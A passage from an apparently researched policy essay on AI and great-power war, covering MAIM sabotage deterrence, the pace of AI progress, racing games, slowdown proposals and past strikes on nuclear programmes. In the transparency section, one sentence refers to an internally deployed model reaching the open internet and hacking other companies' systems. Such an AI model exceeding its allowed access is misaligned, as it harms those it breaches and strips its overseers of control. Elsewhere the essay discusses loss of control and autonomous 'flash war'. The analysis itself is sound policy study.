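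Hendrycks and Khoja describe the sabotage as preemption, though it would be preventive, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### Seeing the danger in time

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how detection could fail. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence, which could lead to a needless attack. Or they might miss a new design for AI models that gave China a decisive lead, in which case deterrence would have failed.

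Chips and data centres are the easiest things to monitor, but they measure only part of progress. Better algorithms can matter as much and leave far fewer traces. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than its American competitors. It surprised senior officials in Washington and many leading American developers. R1 is good evidence that spending and hardware can be misleading measures of progress, but it was easier to detect than a secret project would be, because DeepSeek published it.

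In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that even AI developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that a model may improve a good deal after its main training ends. A foreign intelligence service has to judge the same things with less access. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

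Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful about espionage. Security at most AI companies was lax when they wrote, so a capable intelligence service could probably learn a lot. They also expect inspectors to get better tools, such as checks on where chips are and AI systems that help examine data centres. IAPS thinks China would probably notice in time, but worries that Chinese experts who doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence might misread what their spies find.

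States can find a rival's largest AI projects more easily than they can learn what the projects are for, a problem that treaty inspectors would also face. The threat of sabotage depends on knowing a project's purpose, since the same machines might be serving customers or running thousands of automated researchers. MAIM also gives developers a reason to conceal their progress. Arnold expects that a state worried about sabotage would spread false information to seem further behind than it was.

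### Where to draw the line

AI research can be automated gradually, with each new model doing somewhat more of the work. A rival that would react strongly to a sudden jump may find no single step worth a confrontation. Strategists call this salami slicing. An intelligence recursion is a more definite line than "AGI", a term even Hendrycks and Khoja consider too vague to be useful, but it comes very late. Abecassis describes it as about the last moment a rival could react.

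Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would get one shot down, but the possibility still makes Russia more careful. A state could also use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

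These examples are of limited help with AI. Everyone can recognise a national blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, so the uncertainty is mostly about the response. With AI, the two governments might disagree about whether a triggering event had happened. An American company might consider its latest system a routine improvement while Beijing considered it the start of recursive self-improvement. A minor cyberattack would then be a poor warning, because the company might mistake it for ordinary spying or crime.

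Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these more easily, and there would be years rather than weeks to deal with a violation. But the same chips also run many harmless programs, and he accepts that an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage would work

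Deterrence can work by denial, which persuades a state that its plan will fail, or by punishment, which persuades it that the retaliation would outweigh the gains. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly a threat of denial. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that this threat is weak because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it successfully sabotaged, so it might as well try.

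Suppose that a government values superintelligence at 100, and that an attempt costs 5 and fails with probability q. Trying is worth

100 × (1 − q) − 5

and giving up is worth 0. The government will try unless it thinks that sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of success. If failure also brought a punishment worth 50, it would give up at about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a threat of denial has to be very reliable when the prize is large, and why a government with mediocre saboteurs might be tempted to threaten something worse. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion and thinks that the added punishment would make the whole arrangement much more dangerous. He does see one thing in MAIM's favour, which is that cautious leaders may give up a project that looks likely to fail even when the average payoff favours trying.

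Sabotage may not be so reliable. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can return to the last good one. Abecassis also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It is often called a triumph of sabotage, but it probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that even in open wars, states with leading cyber forces have carried out few cyberattacks that severely damaged a chosen target.

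Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project permanently. A state that insists on racing would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and if it refused every demand to stop, its rivals would at least know its intentions. A delay also matters more when the lead is small, since losing three months would erase a three-month lead but leave most of a two-year lead intact.

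Dispersed computing could weaken the threat further. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer may be able to rebuild a damaged site, move the work elsewhere, train one model across many sites or put its machines underground. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that chips and algorithms keep improving whatever happens to the largest data centres, and that big sites will eventually not be needed to build AI more advanced than today's best. They conclude that deterrence might slow AI for a while but could not stop it permanently.

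For now, the targets are large and few. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the biggest data centres give off so much heat that they would be difficult to put underground, and that dispersing or armouring them would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on AI. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that rivals could agree to keep their computing centralised even after they no longer needed to. This would be an unusual thing to ask of a government, which would have to protect its AI against terrorists and criminals while leaving it exposed to the world's best-equipped intelligence services.

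Delaney of IAPS is unusual in estimating these probabilities. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. If it took such action, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works roughly as its inventors describe. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that MAIM begins and then fails, because China sets American AI back but the United States does not back down. That failure need not mean war, and all these figures are based on one researcher's guesses.

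### Sabotage against a nuclear power

An attacker has to consider how the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney recall that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, in which case the threat to sabotage American AI would be a bluff. Washington might also mistake a real threat for a bluff and continue developing AI until China carried out the threat.

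Physical attacks are even harder to threaten credibly. Mazarr judges that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues warned in 2025 that two states watching each other for signs of a breakthrough might create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM could become more dangerous over time. As AI projects grow more valuable, their owners will protect them better, and AI may help by finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks might then stop working. Better computer security is usually good for safety, but here it could leave missiles as the only threat. That would be "dangerously unstable", because a government would have nothing to try between protest and bombardment. It might also fire at the wrong building if its rival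 had begun to hide its projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, states that fear domination will consider sabotage whether or not the strategy has a name, and it would be better if they discussed limits in advance. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they see the state bidding for total power as the aggressor. Wildeford and Delaney had noted that most governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

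MAIM's defenders are right that a race without it could also end in sabotage, but making sabotage an official policy could still add risk. A government that had publicly promised to stop a rival's project would find it embarrassing to do nothing, even if the evidence was poor. And if attacks on data centres came to seem normal, states with little AI of their own might use them too. Both IAPS and MAIM's defenders mention Russia, which has less hope of competing and so less to lose if states attack each other's computers.

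Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not know whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and nobody has produced evidence that would settle the question. Much depends on whether China wants to stop American AI. Mueller suggests that China might be happy to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. If so, China would undermine its own plan by attacking the leader, and MAIM would describe what China could do more accurately than what it intends to do.

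### Restraint and resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would keep watching the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make its AI industry and wider society harder to damage, by dispersing and defending data centres, strengthening infrastructure and preparing to keep operating during disruptions. RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller have since developed a related strategy based on resilience.

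The disagreement comes largely from different expectations about AI. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so no state will suddenly be able to dominate the others. However capable AI becomes, scientific discoveries will still need testing and factories will still need building. If he is right, there is no single moment worth going to war over, and threatening to attack adds danger without any benefit. If one state could turn a small lead into overwhelming power within months, a promise of restraint would face the commitment problem. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, so he relies more on resilience.

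Resilience also has drawbacks. Mueller notes that a country must pay for most defences in advance, and that protecting some targets achieves little if an attacker can simply choose others. Dispersing and hiding data centres would also make it harder for each government to know what the other was doing, and Mazarr's plan depends on that knowledge. Still, misjudging a rival's progress is less dangerous under his plan than under MAIM. A resilient country that makes this mistake has wasted some money or fallen somewhat behind, while a country committed to sabotage may have attacked a nuclear power.

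### What follows for the pace of AI

MAIM relies on a sequence of steps that take time. Suppose that superintelligence would arrive twelve months after AI took over AI research. A rival might need three months to detect and confirm this, one to decide what to do and four for warnings and talks, leaving four months for limited sabotage if the talks failed. If progress were twice as fast, superintelligence would arrive after six months, before the eight months of detection, decision and talks were over. The rival would have to act on weaker evidence, give up on talks or begin with a heavier attack.

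Better monitoring could save some of that time, but leaders would still need to consult, bargain and convince each other that they were serious. Arnold similarly argues that progress could become so fast that a breakthrough happens before anyone can reliably identify it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the interval between a recursion and superintelligence at months to years. A moderate acceleration might do little harm if the interval is years, but it could make a graduated response impossible if the interval is months.

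The speed that matters here is how fast AI advances after automation begins. A policy that started automation two years earlier without speeding up the later stages would not shorten the twelve months. But it would leave two years less to agree on red lines and build an inspection system, and in late 2026 the dialogue between Washington and Beijing has only just begun.

If deterrence worked, it would also slow AI down, as intended. The extra time might help researchers make AI safer, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states in a standoff would train their systems to prevail over an enemy, which could make the systems harder to control. The delay would also lead to deaths that earlier medicines would have prevented. There would be fewer of these deaths if states stopped only fully automated AI research and left medical uses alone, but the early and easily monitored limits that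 Abecassis favours would probably restrict more of the useful work. Someone who argues for faster AI on humanitarian grounds, and relies on MAIM to keep the peace, therefore has to subtract the deaths caused by MAIM's slowdown from the lives that faster AI would save.

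## Whether faster progress makes war more or less likely

A sudden shift in power can give a state a reason to attack, and threats of sabotage are harder to manage when governments have less time to talk. Both points suggest that slower progress is safer. But slower progress also leaves states guessing for longer about a technology that could upset the balance of power, and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. In the Perry World House collection of September 2025, she argues that fast, visible progress towards AGI would make war less likely. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues nearly the opposite.

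### Kreps against Brundage

Kreps begins with the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell whether a new capability is for attack or defence, because a cautious government will assume it is for attack. This is hard to tell with AI, since much of its progress consists of code, data and experiments inside private companies. Kreps calls the years before AGI a "pre-AGI zone", in which governments know that something important is coming but not how close their rivals are or what those rivals would do to stop them. The longer this period lasts, she argues, the more chances governments have to miscalculate.

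Faster progress would shorten the zone, and AGI might then help keep the peace. Kreps imagines governments using it mainly as a planning tool. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could model how its rival would interpret the move and how the crisis might spread. If both sides ran such simulations with some shared methods, they might agree about the likely results of a step even while they distrusted each other.

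Brundage thinks the pace itself is the problem. Companies in a hurry test less. By 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Their security was also years away from being able to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. He expects armed forces to take similar shortcuts, because caution puts them at a greater disadvantage when a rival is not being cautious. He also worries that diplomacy may not keep up. The superpowers reached a fairly stable balance in the Cold War only after long work on strategic ideas and military contacts, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

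Both writers cite the early nuclear age. Kreps points to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This shows that uncertainty is dangerous, but it fits her argument awkwardly because the uncertain period followed the bomb instead of preceding it. Brundage notes that the superpowers set up a nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that they needed time to learn how to live with the bomb. If AGI is similar, its arrival might begin the most confusing period.

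### Testing the case for speed

Kreps sets out two assumptions that make her case easier to test. She first assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments and rival companies can see published evaluations, the scale of training runs and similar signs of progress, even if designs stay secret. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, between about 2040 and 2055, though less capable forerunners might arrive sooner.

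Transparency looks weaker than she assumed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed what American companies disclose about using AI to automate their own research. In 2020, OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of its GPT-3 model. By 2026, companies were disclosing little about the science behind their models, and the law did not require them to disclose most of what IFP thinks outsiders need to know. California and New York require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internally deployed model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

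Rivals can still learn a good deal from finished products, benchmark scores and the size of data centres. But a frightened government would most want to know about unreleased models and automated research, and the least is disclosed about these. Kreps accepts that China might see secrecy as an advantage, and that a state that opens up could suffer if its rival does not.

Kreps's timeline has held up less well. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, and that a simple forecast by the research organisation METR has AI doing over 99 per cent of such work by 2032. Company leaders have reasons to sound confident, and AI that can do this research might still fall short of AGI. As of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had also shown no recent acceleration. Still, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete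 has been doubling about every seven months, so progress would have to slow sharply for AGI to take until the 2040s. Brundage forecast in 2025 that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. That may prove too early, but it looks more accurate than Kreps's estimate.

The case for speeding up AI progress is weaker if AGI is near. Doubling the pace would remove ten years of uncertainty if AGI were 20 years away, but only two if it is four years away, and governments need those two years to set up inspections and crisis channels. Kreps could reply that the last years before AGI are the most dangerous, so removing two of them is worth a lot. But a faster pace would also make shifts in power most abrupt in those years.

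Whether faster progress makes war more likely also depends on what happens after AGI arrives. Suppose that with slow progress AGI arrives in 20 years, and that the risk of a great-power war until then is 0.2 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent in total. With fast progress AGI arrives after ten years, so the same 20 years include ten years with AGI. The table uses invented figures and adds up the yearly risks.

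| Case | Yearly risk before AGI | Yearly risk after AGI | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.2% | Not reached | 4% |
| Fast progress, calmer afterwards | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Fast progress, no calmer afterwards | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Fast progress, tenser approach | 0.4% | 0.1% | 5% |

Faster progress reduces the total risk of war only if AGI makes war less likely and the rush towards it adds little risk of its own. If the risk in a given year is proportional to how much AI changes that year, doubling the pace would double the yearly risk while halving the number of years before AGI. Faster progress would then not reduce the total risk, even if AGI ended the risk of war entirely.

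Kreps also compares fast, open development with slow, secretive development, although a country could have either speed or openness without the other. If openness is what prevents miscalculation, slow and open development might be better than both. A race would probably reduce openness anyway. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, and the Perry World House collection raises the question of whether competition would make a shared understanding less likely even after AGI arrives.

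### How a faster pace could raise the risk

The three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race reinforce one another. Fear of losing pushes each side to hurry, hurrying leaves less time to learn how to control advanced AI, and each side's attempt to pull ahead gives the other a reason to fight. Whether faster progress itself makes war more likely depends on several conditions.

Faster progress makes a power shift sharper only if it widens the gap between the two sides, and theft of the leader's models could keep that gap small. Brundage expects poor security to keep other states close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. He considers theft dangerous because thieves may use the models recklessly, but theft also makes a sudden American monopoly less likely. Better security has many other advantages, but it could make Beijing somewhat more afraid of being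 left behind.

As with MAIM, a faster pace cuts warning time unless governments can also respond faster. Diplomacy would be hard to speed up. Brundage points out that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate, and their inspection methods took years of research. Intelligence agencies can speed up more easily, and IFP wants the American ones to form a joint organisation to track Chinese AI. But AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues worry that two states could go to war because each believed it would probably win. Faster progress would make estimates of the balance of power go out of date sooner.

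Hasty military use of AI could lead to what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated systems on each side react to one another and cause serious harm before people can step in. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A flash war could happen only if armed forces let AI act by itself or commanders followed its advice without checking it. Brundage accepts that slow procurement and a strong preference for human control may delay this, but he expects competition to weaken both. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, particularly a weaker state that was losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automated launch decisions.

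Karl Mueller of RAND is less worried about accidental war. He finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, which would mean that leaders still have to choose to keep fighting after a clash between machines. He says rapid change might make events less predictable, but leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks. His argument is more reassuring about conventional clashes, where leaders would usually have a chance to stop, than about cases where AI has a role in launching nuclear weapons.

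Fearon doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, but he thinks it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising because they raise the risk of panicked responses. He also notes that a defender does better with time to build countermeasures.

### How a faster pace could lower it

Faster progress could also bring better forecasting tools sooner. These could prevent a war only if they were ready before the crisis and both governments trusted them. Mueller expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because they have many causes and there have been few major wars to learn from. He adds that major wars have often resulted from poor decisions by clever leaders with good information. Kreps thinks the tools could help even without exact predictions, by showing leaders how a rival might misread them. She acknowledges that errors could compound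 through a chain of decisions if officials relied too heavily on the tools' output.

Better forecasts, like other improvements in information, would not solve the deeper problem of commitment. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI could address it by enabling states to make binding commitments. That would be a benefit of earlier AGI, but it is still speculative.

Some advocates of racing hope for a lead so large that no rival would contest it. In a 2024 essay, the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to build a healthy lead, then use some of it to slow down for safety and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war first. For that assumption to hold, the United States would have to pass quickly through the stage at which an attack still looked worthwhile, or China would have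 to miss what was happening. Even then, Fearon's argument implies that a China with secure nuclear forces could resist American demands on its vital interests.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that seeking such a lead invites an attack. "To China, it could look like a closing window," he writes. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became lasting. Seeking such a lead therefore seems the least promising of the routes to peace that depend on speed.

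### Slowing down alone

Calls for a slower pace now come from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says progress will seem fast even at the slower rate. His main worries are losing control of AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption.

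According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he fears China could come to dominate them militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks even this plan would help Beijing.

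In bargaining terms, the effect of a US slowdown depends on how long it is compared with the US lead. If the United States gives up only part of its lead, China has less reason to fear a sudden loss of power, and the United States is still ahead. If it slows for longer than that, power shifts towards China, and the US government, rather than China's, might want to act before it is too late. This is less dangerous than a permanent decline because the United States could speed up again, but doing so would help much less if Chinese AI had already begun to improve itself.

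Nobody can measure the lead precisely enough to apply this rule with confidence. Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, since one country can have the best models while the other has more robots and factories. A drone force also needs minerals, energy, engineers and supply lines. If he is right, a few months' delay in frontier models might hardly change the military balance. Leavy's fear of a slowdown would then be less justified, as would the hope that a slowdown would reassure Beijing.

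Having room to slow down also conflicts with keeping the peace. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead and give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated research. But that lead would give China more cause for alarm. IFP also wants Washington to use the new dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing very rapid progress, though China might reasonably doubt reassurance from a government that is trying to widen its lead.

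A slowdown led by companies raises a different doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have welcomed Amodei's proposal, but their approval would not bind their companies. A Chinese official would have little reason to plan around a voluntary promise that a new chief executive or a bad quarter could end.

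A slowdown need not cover all AI. IFP proposes an "if-then" approach, in which the government and companies set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research that would pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. General progress might still be much faster than today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's follow-up essay includes a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and evaluators inside companies who have the same kind of access as employees.

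These narrower proposals suit the problem of war better than a general slowdown would, because they target the step most likely to shift power suddenly while leaving companies free to work on medicine. They would lower the risk of war only if other governments could see that the companies were complying.

### Slowing down together

An agreed slowdown could reduce fear without letting either side fall behind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses game theory to study when states would want one. In its model, two identical countries each choose once between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. One of them will reach AGI first and receive the larger prize. Their chances are even if they choose the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. Any acceleration imposes a penalty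 on both countries, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone wins three times out of four. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| Shared cost of acceleration | This country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
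|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hold back | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, accelerating pays more whatever the rival does, so both countries race and receive 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared cost is 30, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to. The change comes when the shared cost exceeds

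(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

where x is the chance that a country holding back beats one that accelerates, A is the value of coming first and B the value of coming second. In this example the threshold is 20.

In a second version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any round. They also earn smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. In the case where the shared danger is set at 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as holding back earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, holding back has to earn at least 10 more. An agreement is therefore easier to keep when AGI seems distant, which is a reason to negotiate early. If accelerating also earns more from ordinary AI, this kind of restraint fails unless the shared danger is large enough to outweigh the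 advantage of reaching AGI first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a harsher game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the basic version both sides choose sabotage. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Both RAND studies thus find that a shared danger can make restraint rational, but they give less reason to expect that governments will agree on how large that danger is.

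Neither game shows whether speed causes war. Abraham and colleagues assume from the start that acceleration brings a danger of war, so their model shows how governments might behave if they believed speed was dangerous, but not whether that belief would be correct. The model also treats the two countries as identical and assumes that governments control their companies. Its results would change if coming second brought a strong advantage, for instance through copying.

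Their case for verification is more robust, because in any version of the game a country accelerates if it thinks its rival will. IFP thinks a reliable agreement today would probably need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It wants the American government and industry to build better tools, including a data centre designed to let outsiders verify what it is being used for. Brundage suggests tracking advanced chips and requiring owners to account for their use, until the amount of unexplained "dark compute" is small enough to tolerate. This would work only as long as advanced AI needs large numbers of such chips.

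Enforcing an agreement could also bring back the danger of war. Brundage's penalties for breaking the rules range from losing access to chips to sanctions and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. He argues that this threat differs from an ordinary preventive strike because it applies only after a state has broken a known standard. That would make an attack easier to foresee, and perhaps to avoid. But if the violator were China or the United States, it would still be an attack on a nuclear power. An agreement is therefore likely to lower the risk most if it can detect cheating early enough for chip restrictions or a matching increase in speed to be an adequate response.

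### Measures that could help at any speed

Mueller argues that the AI race could cause a war that would not otherwise happen only if leaders became more interested in using force and deterrence then failed. Most arguments about the pace of AI progress concern leaders' interest in using force, while his three approaches address deterrence.

Denial can include defending data centres, keeping spare capacity and protecting researchers from assassination or corruption. The attacker can see these measures in advance, so they do not depend on threats or promises. As for punishment, Mueller thinks existing nuclear and conventional forces already do much to discourage large attacks. Threats to punish smaller attacks might be more believable if likely targets were placed near civilians, because an attack would then be more likely to cause escalation. This placement would also make any attack deadlier,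 and it is the opposite of MAIM, which would put data centres far from cities.

Reassurance makes peace more attractive to the rival. It could include joint research between American and Chinese companies, more openness or shared technology. Mueller cautions that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments judge actions more than words. He advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he accepts that companies seeking investment have more influence over such talk than Washington does. The industry's calls for a slowdown also make it harder for Beijing to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues count that dismissal as one reason to doubt that preventive war will happen.

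The approaches can conflict, because a country cannot both protect its AI completely and leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. Mueller prefers measures with few such conflicts. Resilient data centres do not threaten anyone, and a better ability to identify attackers helps a country punish them without adding much offensive power. Rendall and colleagues suggest another such measure, sharing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would have harmed both countries.

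*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) turns the preference for resilience into a national strategy. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. That makes it useful while governments disagree about the pace of AI progress. It still depends partly on that pace, because backup sites and new defences take time to build, and a sudden advance could come before they were ready.

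Resilience does little for a rival that fears the United States will use AI to destroy it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how Washington could show that it would not do so, even if AI made it easy. The paper identifies two main difficulties. A promise that would be damaging to break today might seem safe to break once AI had made the United States far richer and stronger, and a government with peaceful intentions might become aggressive or be replaced by one that is. Public promises alone are therefore weak. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to gain from it.

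Patell and Guest look for measures that would make such a promise harder to break or leave whoever broke it worse off. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave. The government could change its rules for using powerful AI or the powers needed to start a war, and hardware might block certain dangerous capabilities. More speculative options include placing something valuable in escrow or building AI that automatically becomes less capable under certain conditions. They accept that none of this would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it aggressively.

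A real government would be less certain, and partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI can give a state overwhelming power, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will then get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use it to destroy China's government. The combined risk is 28 per cent. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 30 per cent, the combined risk would fall to about 17 per cent. In the earlier example, a declining state attacked only if it put the chance of a sudden loss of power above about 22 per cent. If a similar threshold applied here, that reduction in risk would prevent the attack.

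This complicates Kreps's view that uncertainty is the problem. Uncertainty about a rival's intentions during a crisis can lead to mistakes, but uncertainty about whether AI will bring overwhelming power gives a government a reason to wait. Faster, more visible progress might reduce both kinds of uncertainty, but its effect on the risk of war would depend on what it revealed.

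## The historical record of preventive attacks and arms races

Governments have faced a similar choice since the 1940s whenever an enemy set out to build nuclear weapons. They could attack the programme early or accept a rival that would soon be much harder to defeat. No past weapons programme closely resembles AGI, but the nuclear cases at least show how often governments that feared a shift in power chose to attack.

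### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

The standard dataset comes from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010). It covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A case counts as serious consideration if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. Kreps, a political scientist, also argues that faster AI progress could steady relations between states.

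A companion article extends the record of attacks to 2007 and counts 16. Most happened during wars already under way. Allied forces repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

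Governments have considered such attacks much more often than they have carried them out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes ten pairs of states, excluding Iran, in which one considered attacking the other but never did. India may have come closest. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but her government called it off at the last minute. The real number is probably higher, since a discussion that led to no attack is easier to hide than a bombing.

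Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear programme if they had already fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. The link with past fighting was fairly strong, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Another team later reran the original data and code and got the same estimate, which confirms the calculation, but a pattern drawn from so few attacks could still be misleading.

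In 2012 the two authors judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Israel attacked Iran in 2025, but the two countries had exchanged missile strikes in 2024, so the pattern held in a sense. Still, a government reassured by the pattern in 2012 would have needed to notice that conditions had since changed.

An earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), reports that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This finding is less alarming for AI than it sounds, because the study concerned targets without nuclear weapons, whose retaliation a stronger attacker could usually survive.

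### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Iraq's Osirak reactor was officially a civilian research facility. France had supplied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, monitored it. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make several nuclear bombs. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

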